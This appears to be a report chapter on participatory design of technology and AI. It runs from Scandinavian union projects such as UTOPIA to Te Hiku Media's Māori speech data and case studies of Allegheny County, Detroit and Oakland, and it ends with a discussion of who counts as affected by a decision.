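In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, working with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, started its own research on the systems that managers used to plan and control production. Under the original, conventional plan, researchers would study a few systems and survey the union's goals, while local unions at four workplaces advised them. But as Pelle Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design*, union members could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems, with the researchers helping them. Groups of workers met at least twice a week, starting from problems that everyone on the shop floor knew. The project led to a national agreement with employers in 1975, which required managers to tell workers' representatives about planned computer systems before putting decisions into effect, in terms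 a non-specialist could understand.

The Swedish DEMOS project, which also began in 1975, shows why workers might want more than seats on a committee. The State Railways planned to introduce a system called ISA-KLAR at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system divided each repair into tiny steps, such as fetching two tools, walking to the carriage, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and prescribed their order and timing. Every management project group included at least one union representative, but these representatives had almost no influence because the groups discussed technical details and never how the shop should plan its work.

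In March 1976 the union set up its own 14-member investigation group. At first it wanted the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. After discussion, the group and the researchers agreed that the greater danger was a system that took the skill out of repair work. The group demanded that management stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides had agreed on its design and use. The national union supported the demand, and management accepted it. Repair workers then drew up an alternative in which teams planned their own work and every worker learned every task.

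Ehn concludes that participation in design is not enough by itself. A union also needs to build its own knowledge, independently of management, or its representatives can only react to other people's plans. Workers' share in decisions also had legal limits. From January 1977 a Swedish law required employers to negotiate before making major changes in production, but if the talks failed, the employer still decided.

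### UTOPIA

These projects gave workers some influence over how an employer introduced a computer system, but the workers could choose only among the systems manufacturers sold. UTOPIA, which began in 1981, therefore set out to design new technology. Its name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from the perspective of skilled work. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and other former members look back on the project. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started it and supplied five participants, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. They worked with researchers from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University on tools for image processing and for newspaper page make-up, the job of arranging text and pictures on a page.

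The researchers began by drawing the usual diagrams of information flows, and had great difficulty communicating with the graphic workers. Communication improved when they built mock-ups out of cheap materials, including wooden mice, paper menus and an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used with lead type, so they could imagine working with a laser printer. A typographer sitting at a mock workstation could explain that the screen had to be big enough for a full spread, and could demonstrate to the designers what cropping a picture meant.

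The project's members called this exchange mutual learning. The graphic workers learned what computers could do, and the designers learned something of the craft. Ehn uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why interviews were a poor substitute. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but people can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to put it into words. A typographer's sense of a well-balanced page is also knowledge of this second kind. The admissions nurse in the hospital example may recognise a patient who is about to get worse without being able to state a rule for it, and a carer may know that a relative's "I'm fine" means the opposite.

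UTOPIA's members wrote requirements for a text and image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and studied a pilot version of the image tools in production use at the newspaper Aftonbladet. Before the full system reached the market, the manufacturer ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. The project's methods outlasted the product, and in 2000 Bødker and colleagues wrote that most developers at least said they supported involving users early.

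Union backing gave the UTOPIA project funding and a way into negotiations with employers. According to Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, most of the money came from the Centre for Working Life, which was financed by a wage tax on all employers, and the union also contributed. In 1983 the project published its requirements as a guide to what workers should ask of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Typographers without a union might have designed an equally good screen, but employers would not have had to discuss it with them. The last issue of the project's newsletter went to all of the union's roughly 50,000 members.

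Lundin also cites a 1990 observation that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA may have contributed to this, though strong unions could have protected the jobs without it. The unions also did not always agree. Computers blurred the line between typesetting and journalism, and Ehn feared that rivalry between the two groups' unions would do more to defeat the project's aims than newspaper owners or equipment vendors would.

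### Tools and systems

UTOPIA's designers wanted a computer to extend a craft as a good hand tool does. They called this the tool perspective and contrasted it with the system perspective, in which technology is a structure that directs the people who work within it. ISA-KLAR clearly fits the system perspective, since it would have determined which bolt a repair worker removed next. Shneiderman's "supertools" resemble the Scandinavian ideal because the user stays in charge of them. But Shneiderman mostly asks whether people can direct a finished tool, while the Scandinavians also wanted them to help decide what to build.

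The admissions ranking could become a tool for the nurse, who might use it to spot an urgent case in a long list. But it can't be a tool for the patients, who don't use it and are sorted by it however skilfully the nurse handles it. The argument from craft skill therefore doesn't extend to patients. Including them in participatory design needs a different justification, such as their knowledge of their own lives or their right to a say.

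### A designer who guesses correctly

Participatory and value-sensitive designers both use interviews and prototypes, and one project can follow both traditions. Value-sensitive design requires designers to take people's values into account, while participatory design requires designers to share the decision with those people.

Suppose a hospital designer consults no patients or carers but, by luck or good judgement, writes exactly the ranking rule they would have written after months of meetings.

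A value-sensitive designer would object that the guess needed checking. A good survey could answer this objection, and if the patients confirmed that the rule reflected their values, the hospital would have no reason to change anything. An advocate of participatory design would still object, because the survey let the patients confirm the rule but not refuse it. If the managers replaced the rule next year, the patients would have no more say than before.

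People can also share in a decision that doesn't take everyone's values into account. A patients' panel with full authority over the ranking might vote to put smokers last without discussing how this would affect them. Any smokers on the panel would have shared in the decision by voting, but nobody would have considered their interest in fair treatment.

### Better results, or a right to take part

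Ehn gives two reasons for participation. The practical one is that skilled users know things that designers don't, so involving them produces better systems. The political one is the democratic ideal that everyone should take part equally in decisions about their own life. A company can accept the practical reason without the political one. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and save time and money. The people who took part didn't need to benefit, and were very unlikely to gain any power.

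If better results are the only reason to consult patients, they lost nothing when the hospital designer guessed correctly. Meetings would have taken months and produced the same rule. The hospital should still consult patients about the next system, because the designer may guess wrong and because people may resist a rule less if they helped write it. But the argument from better results weakens as designers get better at predicting what people want. Some researchers have proposed replacing human participants with AI stand-ins, which would be cheaper. Agnew and colleagues objected in 2024 that this conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion that justify participation. Someone who cared only about results would have little reason to accept this objection if the stand-ins were accurate.

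If people have a right to take part, the hospital wronged its patients even though it gave them the rule they would have chosen. A grown woman whose parents arranged her marriage without asking her would have a similar complaint, even if they picked the man she wanted. A right to take part would also hold in some cases where participation made the result worse, so the hospital might have to accept a ranking that filled beds more slowly. But the right doesn't settle how large a share in the decision patients should have. Many union members were disappointed with the Swedish law of 1977 because it left the final decision to employers.

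The two reasons also lead to different views of people who stay away. Ehn reports that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, and that some stopped coming. If participation is a right, a patient who chooses not to attend has not been treated unfairly, provided that the invitation was genuine. If it is a way to get better results, each absence leaves a gap in what the designers know, and they may need to pay people to attend or make the meetings more fun, as Ehn and colleagues tried to do with role play and games.

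### The Aarhus framework for AI

Four decades after UTOPIA, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, applied the Scandinavian tradition to machine learning. Most of the 48 authors work at Aarhus University, and one of them, Susanne Bødker, was a member of UTOPIA. They concentrate on systems that people adapt from general-purpose models, such as large language models, because no community process can meet the cost of training the models themselves. They take five principles from earlier participatory design:

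- **Mutual learning:** designers and communities teach each other, including about how an AI system adapts to the people who use it.
- **Future alternatives:** people compare several possible futures and don't have to accept any use of AI as inevitable.
- **Artifact ecologies:** designers study the tools, habits and institutions that a new system will join.
- **Empowerment and mediation:** technology should be an instrument that strengthens groups and communities as well as individuals.
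- **Emancipatory practices and democracy:** designers accept that their work is political, and make room for people whom an imbalance of power would otherwise exclude.

They then identify four challenges in designing AI. The first is specialisation. Developers narrow a general model to a task indirectly, through examples and feedback, so it is hard for others to see or dispute the behaviour they have chosen. The second is "multimodality and distributed ecosystems". Systems collect voices, images and sensor readings across many devices, until people can no longer trace where their data has gone. The third is emergent behaviour. A system can act in ways its designers didn't foresee, so a community has to keep renegotiating what counts as acceptable. The fourth is human augmentation, which raises the question of how much work people should hand over. In the hospital, patients could take part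 in specialisation by judging pairs of imaginary cases, and could deal with emergent behaviour by reviewing the actual rankings every few months.

The framework's best example of people shaping a model comes from a school. Many teachers knew AI mainly as something students used to cheat. Bilstrup and colleagues formed a team of high-school teachers of students' first language, education researchers, language-technology researchers and scholars of digital humanities. The team developed tools that let a class train a language model. In one exercise, students label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, which requires them to read each sentence closely and discuss what the language meant when Andersen wrote it. They then test the model and revise their labels. The project combines data from several classrooms to train stronger models, which those classrooms can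 use. Students also grade arguments from good to bad, which shows them how the people who label data put norms into a language model.

These students influence how the model behaves, but participants in the other cases mostly influenced other parts of the system. Quality inspectors at the LEGO Group rejected augmented-reality glasses for measuring bricks, so the designers built a display into the table instead, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Farmers persuaded a weather company to redraw its maps, but they don't own the weather stations in their fields or the data the stations produce.

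All these cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. Elmqvist and colleagues chose projects that at least one of them already knew, and they describe the cases' purpose as "analytical rather than empirical". Later, though, they present the same cases as evidence that participation produces better outcomes and saves money by avoiding rework. The cases can't establish this because none compares a participatory project with a similar one that left people out. The LEGO inspectors might have rejected the glasses just as firmly in an ordinary product trial, although perhaps after the company had spent more on them.

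### A community that owns its data

Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, goes further than sharing decisions with outside designers. It is a charitable media and technology organisation, founded in 1990, that belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2024). It builds software that recognises speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and had decades of radio recordings to work with. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, its archive holds around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, it trains its models only on material given with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership.

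Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. It then ran a public campaign to recruit more speakers, including children and people learning the language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and supplied over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku holds the data under a licence named after kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, which allows it to use the recordings only to benefit Māori people. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance and also covers partnerships with outside bodies.

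By May 2026 the speech recogniser was 92 per cent accurate for te reo Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Te Hiku has released the model under its guardianship licence and also offers an app, Rongo, for practising pronunciation. The government funds Te Hiku's seven-year Papa Reo project. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes the project's aim as helping smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools while keeping control of their data. Another publicly funded project will use the transcription tool to bring Māori and English sources together for decisions about climate change, according to *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page from MBIE, New Zealand's business and innovation ministry.

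Ownership protects Te Hiku from what happened to UTOPIA, whose participants could do nothing when the manufacturer sold the system they had helped to specify. But ownership doesn't determine who within the community should decide. Some Māori technologists reject the idea of owning data at all. At a workshop reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Amber Craig described information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own. A speaker in The Spinoff's article says that knowledge about a family or tribe is inherently collective. On that view, one person's consent to a recording may not be enough if the recording is about the whole family.

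### People with no organisation behind them

Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that Scandinavian participatory design arose under conditions that may no longer exist anywhere, including strong unions, social democratic government and fairly homogeneous societies. They also cite Harrington and colleagues, who call the design workshop "an affluent and privileged activity". Even in Scandinavia, unions had weakened by 2000, when Bødker and colleagues admitted that they themselves had become "more of designers than of politicians".

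The techniques transfer easily. In a European project that began in 1998, children in Swedish and English primary schools worked with adults to invent storytelling machines, using mock-ups much as the typographers had. But the techniques don't give anyone power. Bødker and colleagues recall a later project at a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, where they worked with managers as well as staff. They occasionally forgot how a design group's members stood in relation to the rest of the organisation, and they warn that a friendly atmosphere can easily seduce everyone "until the real power issues show up".

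Ehn borrows an explanation of workers' solidarity from the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard. Workers come to think of themselves as "we" because they are physically close, work under similar conditions, face similar problems, and interpret those problems in the same way. People waiting for a hospital bed have little of this. They wait in separate homes with different illnesses, most of them hope to leave the list soon, and they compete for the same beds. They also can't go on strike. Patients with chronic illnesses are better placed to act together, because they deal with the hospital for years and may already have an association.

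Te Hiku shows that the organisation doesn't have to be a union. It was a radio station that elders already trusted when it began collecting speech for AI. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, another of the Aarhus group's cases, have a community and an AI strategy that puts human editors first. But these groups had organised before anyone invited them to help design AI, so their success is weak evidence about people who haven't organised.

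The railway workers in Örebro asked for money to run their own parallel investigation, and wanted management to count it as part of the cost of any new system. A hospital could similarly pay for a patients' group to hire its own technical adviser, and promise not to launch the ranking until the group had reported. European Union data-protection law requires much less. Before high-risk processing of personal data, an organisation must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", and Elmqvist and colleagues point out that this wording gives the organisation considerable room to decide when to consult.

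## How much say participants get in practice

A hospital could post patients a questionnaire about its ranking system or give them a veto over it, and call either one participation. Researchers therefore grade participation by how much power it gives people. Many start from a scale that Arnstein drew up in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), after advising the US housing department on a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods.

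### Degrees of participation

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to correct them. In Arnstein's example of therapy, a Pennsylvania father whose baby died after a hospital doctor told him to take it home complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, and the board invited him to childcare sessions. Arnstein calls the next three rungs tokenism: informing, consultation and placation. People at these levels hear about plans, answer surveys or sit on advisory committees, but officials still make the decisions. Residents have power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

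Philadelphia reached the partnership rung. The city wrote a grant application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to protest unless they had time to review it, and then rewrote the section on participation. Residents gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month to pay for their own organisers and planners. The city could not send a plan to its council until it had settled any disagreement with them. Of the first 75 cities in the programme, only about 15 shared significant power, and residents had angrily demanded it in all but one of those.

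Power also depends on who sets the options. Surveys paid for with anti-poverty funds repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most answered without knowing their other options, such as free health insurance, and assumed a small request was more likely to succeed.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) define four modes of participation in AI projects, drawing on Arnstein and several design traditions. The hospital examples are this report's own illustrations.

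| Mode | What participants do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Patients rank three admission rules in a survey |
| Include | Discuss options that others have set | A patients' panel debates the three rules |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Patients and designers draft new rules, and managers choose one |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Patients run the project and can decide against a ranking system |

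Delgado and colleagues also ask why a project needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. The answers for a single project can fall under different modes. For example, the hospital might give patients full control of the letters it sends them but only consult them about the ranking rule.

The four modes match Arnstein's rungs only roughly. Patients may collaborate on a draft while managers still make the decision, which Arnstein would class as tokenism. Delgado and colleagues don't recommend ownership for every project, and Arnstein took seriously the arguments that community control can cost more, break up public services and let opportunists exploit their own neighbours.

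### Two counts of participatory projects

Delgado and colleagues applied their framework to 80 research papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example the way a system explains its output. Only 8 let them contribute to the model, such as the information it uses, the goal it optimises or the threshold at which it flags a case. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI, though this is partly a result of how the papers were chosen. A team that dropped AI after talking to people would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system.

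Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 engaged those people only once. A hospital working this way might hold one workshop on the layout of the nurse's screen after its managers had set the ranking rule.

The interviewees often wanted to do more, but had to work within deadlines, budgets and company targets. One who worked on social welfare said that children had no agency in the project because the law treats them as incapable of making decisions. Many teams used stand-ins, such as actors who played the patients for a health counselling bot. Other teams trained models on people's choices and let the models vote on their behalf. One researcher who did this compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target", having found that participants' priorities changed while they were answering the questions.

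*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings, gives a more encouraging picture. People took part in problem formulation in 85 of the projects (65 per cent) and in governance in 72 (55 per cent), but they helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in 9.

The two studies agree that few projects give participants a say in the model itself. They differ on how many give them a say in its purpose, with 10 per cent in the earlier study and 65 per cent in the atlas, probably because they included different kinds of projects. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and leaves out those that only tested a product on users. Many of the interface workshops in the earlier study might not have qualified. Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI publications,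 while Mushkani also looked for public registers of algorithms and community-run language projects. The atlas counts front-line staff as participants too, so a project could qualify because the admissions nurse had influence, even if patients had none. An entry under problem formulation means that people could influence that stage, not that they decided it.

Neither sample is representative. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census, because the searches relied mainly on English and German sources and projects with communications staff are easier to find. Delgado and colleagues may have missed projects that nobody wrote up for a computing conference. Nobody can yet say what share of participatory projects let people help decide what a system is for.

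### Allegheny County's screening tool

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, looked for what organisations did with what people told them, which counting projects doesn't show. They searched 22 public documents about three American systems and compared the official accounts with what community groups and campaigners had said.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county hotline, the tool scores the family's risk, and call screeners use the score to help decide how to respond. In 2019, Brown and colleagues, who did participatory research with affected families, recorded an objection to the whole premise of such tools: that they treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

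In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services addresses whether the local community was involved in the decision to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In the answer quoted by Pandey and Saxena, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six project-specific meetings. According to material from a public-records request, MuckRock's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool RFP Responses and Development Materials*, the early meetings were for key outside stakeholders and funders. The county then held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union.

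An evaluation for the county lists caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the people consulted. It also describes a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, in which the presenters said it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena found no document that listed affected families as participants, and none in which the county considered the objection about poverty.

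A parent could still have attended an open meeting without appearing in the records. Families also had advocates there. Scott Hollander, who runs KidsVoice, which advocates for children in the welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously. But a children's advocate may not share the concerns of a parent whom the tool has scored.

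The second version of Allegheny County's screening tool no longer used records of public benefits such as food assistance, according to the Department of Human Services' methods report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). These records come close to measuring poverty directly, so families might have welcomed the change. But in the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county attributes the new version to an independent evaluation and its own commitment to continuous improvement, so the change is not evidence that families' objections had any effect.

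Call screeners may have done more for families than the meetings did. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up a report. The screeners could depart from the algorithm's score, and their judgement reduced the disparity to 9 per cent. This protected people who had little say in the algorithm's design.

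For a later programme, Hello Baby, the county did consult families. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists feedback sessions with families who had used prevention services, with a focus on fathers, and states that "all input was incorporated". That can't be literally true if anyone asked the county not to go ahead, and it doesn't show what anyone asked for.

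### Facial recognition in Detroit

Project Green Light is a video surveillance programme run by the Detroit police. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police department added facial recognition in 2017 under a contract with DataWorks Plus, without public input or the city council's approval. A coalition of civil rights groups wanted the police to stop using it.

The council debated the contract on 29 September 2020. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a councilmember, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime want the police to have every available tool. The council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had turned a charge of racial injustice into one more preference about policing, which other preferences could outweigh.

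The next year the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. Campaigners had won a real change in the rules, but the police can still act without the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. Petty predicted that the police would use repeated extensions to get around the ordinance.

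After years of organising, Petty was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena think an institution harms people when it keeps inviting them to speak and never answers, because they gradually stop feeling able to act politically. On this view, Detroit would have wronged Petty even if the software had worked perfectly.

### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

In Oakland, California, residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. In January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. A later ordinance requires the city to get the council's approval before acquiring any surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation, and may approve the technology only if it determines that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must also report every year on their use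 of surveillance technology.

The campaigners wanted a say in what the police could buy, and partly got it. Pandey and Saxena identify four features of this case that the other two lacked. The law already allowed for a binding refusal before anyone proposed a particular purchase, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and scrutiny continued after approval. By contrast, the people at Allegheny County's meetings had no legal standing to stop the tool.

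Even so, the commission would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, because it only advises the elected councillors, who make the decision and can issue a binding refusal. Pandey and Saxena don't describe any purchase that the commission's advice prevented, so their evidence shows that the city had to follow a stricter procedure, but not how often that procedure changed the outcome.

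The city also resisted the procedure. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice went to court, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the documents. The official records that Pandey and Saxena examined give the number of acquisitions reviewed but do not mention this complaint.

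### Whether official records filter out refusal

Pandey and Saxena explain all three cases by the "legibility trap". They build on the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify the things they govern in order to administer them. A public agency can account only for the participation it has recorded, and it decides in advance what to record, such as attendance and themes in the feedback. A demand not to build the system fits none of these categories, so it goes unrecorded, however sincere the officials are.

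The hospital could make this mistake by giving patients a comment form with boxes for waiting times, staff and the website. A patient who thinks that no software should rank sick people has no box for this view. A clerk might file the comment under "other", and the hospital would then report that it had received 40 comments and addressed the main themes. Benefit recipients in Amsterdam raised this kind of objection when they opposed the whole idea of a model for detecting welfare fraud.

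The explanation doesn't fit Detroit well. Pandey and Saxena's source for the council meeting is a report by the radio station WDET that quotes Petty, so the demand to stop is in the public record, and the council heard it and voted it down. The complaint that councillors didn't answer Petty's argument about race is stronger than the one that the record filtered it out.

The Allegheny case fits better, but the timing weakens the evidence. The study that recorded families' objection to scoring poverty appeared three years after the tool's launch, so it doesn't show that anyone raised the objection at the county's meetings. The county may have kept the objection out of those meetings by not inviting the people who would have raised it.

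Pandey and Saxena argue that Oakland supports their theory because the city was legally required to get community review before acting, while Allegheny only recorded that it had consulted people. They would abandon the theory if someone found a co-design project that gave a community real accountability over a working public system without any outside legal authority. They found no such project in the literature they reviewed.

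Oakland still counts against the strongest version of their claim. It also documented participation thoroughly, with minutes and annual reports, yet participation still constrained its decisions. The main difference was that the law required the council to respond to the commission. Participants' lack of power explains more of these cases than record-keeping does, although poor records make that lack of power harder to see. Three American cases can't settle the matter, especially as two researchers had to judge what was missing from the documents.

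People have also stopped a system without being invited to take part. In *Democratizing AI*, Gilman describes a Brooklyn landlord's 2019 plan to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition. The tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

### Participation-washing and enforceable power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the appearance of participation to make their decisions look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who pick out traffic lights in online security checks and photographers whose pictures end up in training data both contribute work to machine learning, often without consent or pay. A company could count millions of these people as participants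 without giving any of them a say.

Consultation is usually a short project, but participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues think such partnerships conflict with the technology industry's wish to sell one product everywhere. If a vendor consulted patients at one hospital and then sold the ranking system to fifty others, the patients at those fifty would not have been consulted. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for people's consent before using their work, paying them, designing each consultation for its setting, and keeping a public database of failures.

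Birhane and colleagues similarly ask who is meant to benefit most from participation. The charge of participation-washing fits some of the cases better than others. Detroit's council may have been wrong to overrule its critics, but it did so openly and did not present them as supporters. Allegheny County came closer to participation-washing when it answered a question about the community's part in a decision by citing the number of meetings.

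In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) trace the problem to developers' control over whom to invite and which suggestions to accept. This control gives developers arbitrary power over everyone else, even if they use it kindly. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare them to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that this will last. The hospital designer who happened to guess the patients' preferred rule has the same kind of power.

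Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore argue that participation needs "teeth". They propose that the law should require an independent party with training in stakeholder inclusion to join the design process, advise on whom to include and check that developers consider what people tell them. Developers would have to disclose the input and explain how they used it, and participants could contest the explanation. They also want to explore co-operatives and other forms of shared ownership, since the companies that own the computing power can otherwise set the terms. UTOPIA's graphic workers had a union, which gave their participation some teeth.

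The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objected in 2022 that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions. He thought the usual justifications for accepting these drawbacks were weak because AI creates no coercion beyond what institutions already exercise. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI. Their reply supports public control over AI in general better than it supports a patients' panel for one hospital's software. The disagreement matters less in Allegheny and Detroit, because child-welfare agencies and police forces coerce people with or without AI.

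Oakland's experience suggests that participants need both legal power and the means to use it. The volunteers there had a right to review surveillance technology but no staff to extract documents from the police. The residents in Philadelphia could pay their own planners and organisers, and Arnstein thought partnership worked best when a citizens' group could hire and fire its own experts.

### Whether limited participation is better than none

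Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees defended limited participation. One admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing.

Arnstein's own examples partly support this argument. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and advice and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood. The residents changed the project's purpose through consultation alone, but only because the planners were willing to listen.

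Gilman also draws support from American environmental law. Since 1969, federal agencies have had to prepare an impact statement, with public comment, before any major action that might significantly affect the environment. Studies suggest that this process can improve environmental outcomes, and it has led agencies to abandon some projects that the public was likely to oppose. Those abandoned projects are also evidence against a general version of the legibility trap, because they show that a documented procedure can make refusal more likely.

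Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation may be worse than none. It can exploit participants, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or replace something better. Officials in New Haven held a large public meeting about a funding proposal they had already written. They asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and told residents that this was participation. The residents were angry enough to demand control of the programme. They later won 11 of the 21 seats on its board and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant.

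Two hours with patients would probably improve the hospital's system if the designers learned something from them, but the session would do harm if the hospital later told a regulator that patients had approved the ranking.

### A ledger of influence

An organisation can make such a claim more easily when nobody can check what its consultation changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links each contribution to its effects on an AI system.

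Suppose people at a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of public squares. The ledger stores their comment, the terms on which they gave it and any payment. The developers record the change they made in response and attach a test, perhaps a set of prompts and a guide for scoring the pictures. They repeat the test on each new version. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to pause the feature until the developers fix it. People whose tests keep finding faults earn credits, which the organisation can turn into payment.

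In the hospital, people who live alone could contribute a test that compares two equally sick patients, only one of whom has relatives to phone the ward. Running the test after each update might show that the system had begun to favour patients with attentive families.

Mushkani checked the public documentation of four urban AI projects against the ledger's requirements. None fully explained which contributions had led to which changes, and only one gave its terms for paying participants. The ledger addresses this gap, but Mushkani has not yet tested it in a working public system. The ledger has no legal force of its own, so a voucher can stop a feature only if the organisation has agreed to honour it or a contract requires it to. Mushkani also warns that organisations might focus on filling in the fields without giving up any power.

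The ledger would also record patients' influence on the system better than their refusal of it. If patients ask for a different ranking rule, the hospital can link their request to a new version of the software. If they ask for no ranking at all and the hospital goes ahead, it could still enter the request, and an auditor could see from the missing link that the request had led to no change. But patients could not make the hospital explain its decision unless a law or contract gave them that right.

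## Who counts as affected and how conflicting values are combined

Even a hospital that wants to share its decision with the people affected has to work out who they are and what to do when they disagree. People with chronic illnesses and people waiting for a minor operation may favour different but reasonable ranking rules, and the software can follow only one.

### The all-affected principle

Participatory designers often rely on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had odd consequences. For example, it might mean that people who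 pay more tax deserve more say over spending. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his own people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin identified a deeper problem, which is that who is affected depends on a decision nobody has made yet. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the argument through a choice between two options. Suppose the hospital has enough money either to buy the ranking software, which will change how long people wait for a bed, or to enlarge its dialysis clinic, which will matter only to people with kidney disease. If only those whose lives actually change may vote, the right voters are the people waiting for beds if the software wins and the kidney patients if the clinic wins, so nobody could draw up the list of voters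 until the vote was over.

The obvious solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. That would include almost everybody in almost every decision, because almost any use of money or time has alternatives that would have helped somebody else. The hospital, for example, could also spend the money on a children's ward or give it to a hospital in another country. Goodin accepted this conclusion and thought that, ideally, almost every person on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, and that practical arrangements should come as close to this as they can.

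Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle because it seemed to show how to separate one group of voters from another, and on Goodin's reading there are no such boundaries. The hospital should not necessarily ask as many people as it can, because the reasons against consulting the whole world may also apply to consulting the whole country.

Goodin thought that including too many people did no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Suppose a ranking rule affects 1,000 patients, and a million other people may vote on it. If those million split evenly, the patients decide. But if 50.5 per cent of them vote to rank smokers lower because they dislike them, they outnumber the rest by 10,000, and the patients can't overturn the result even if they all agree. Lagerspetz points out that people often vote from prejudice or from a wish to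 control how others live.

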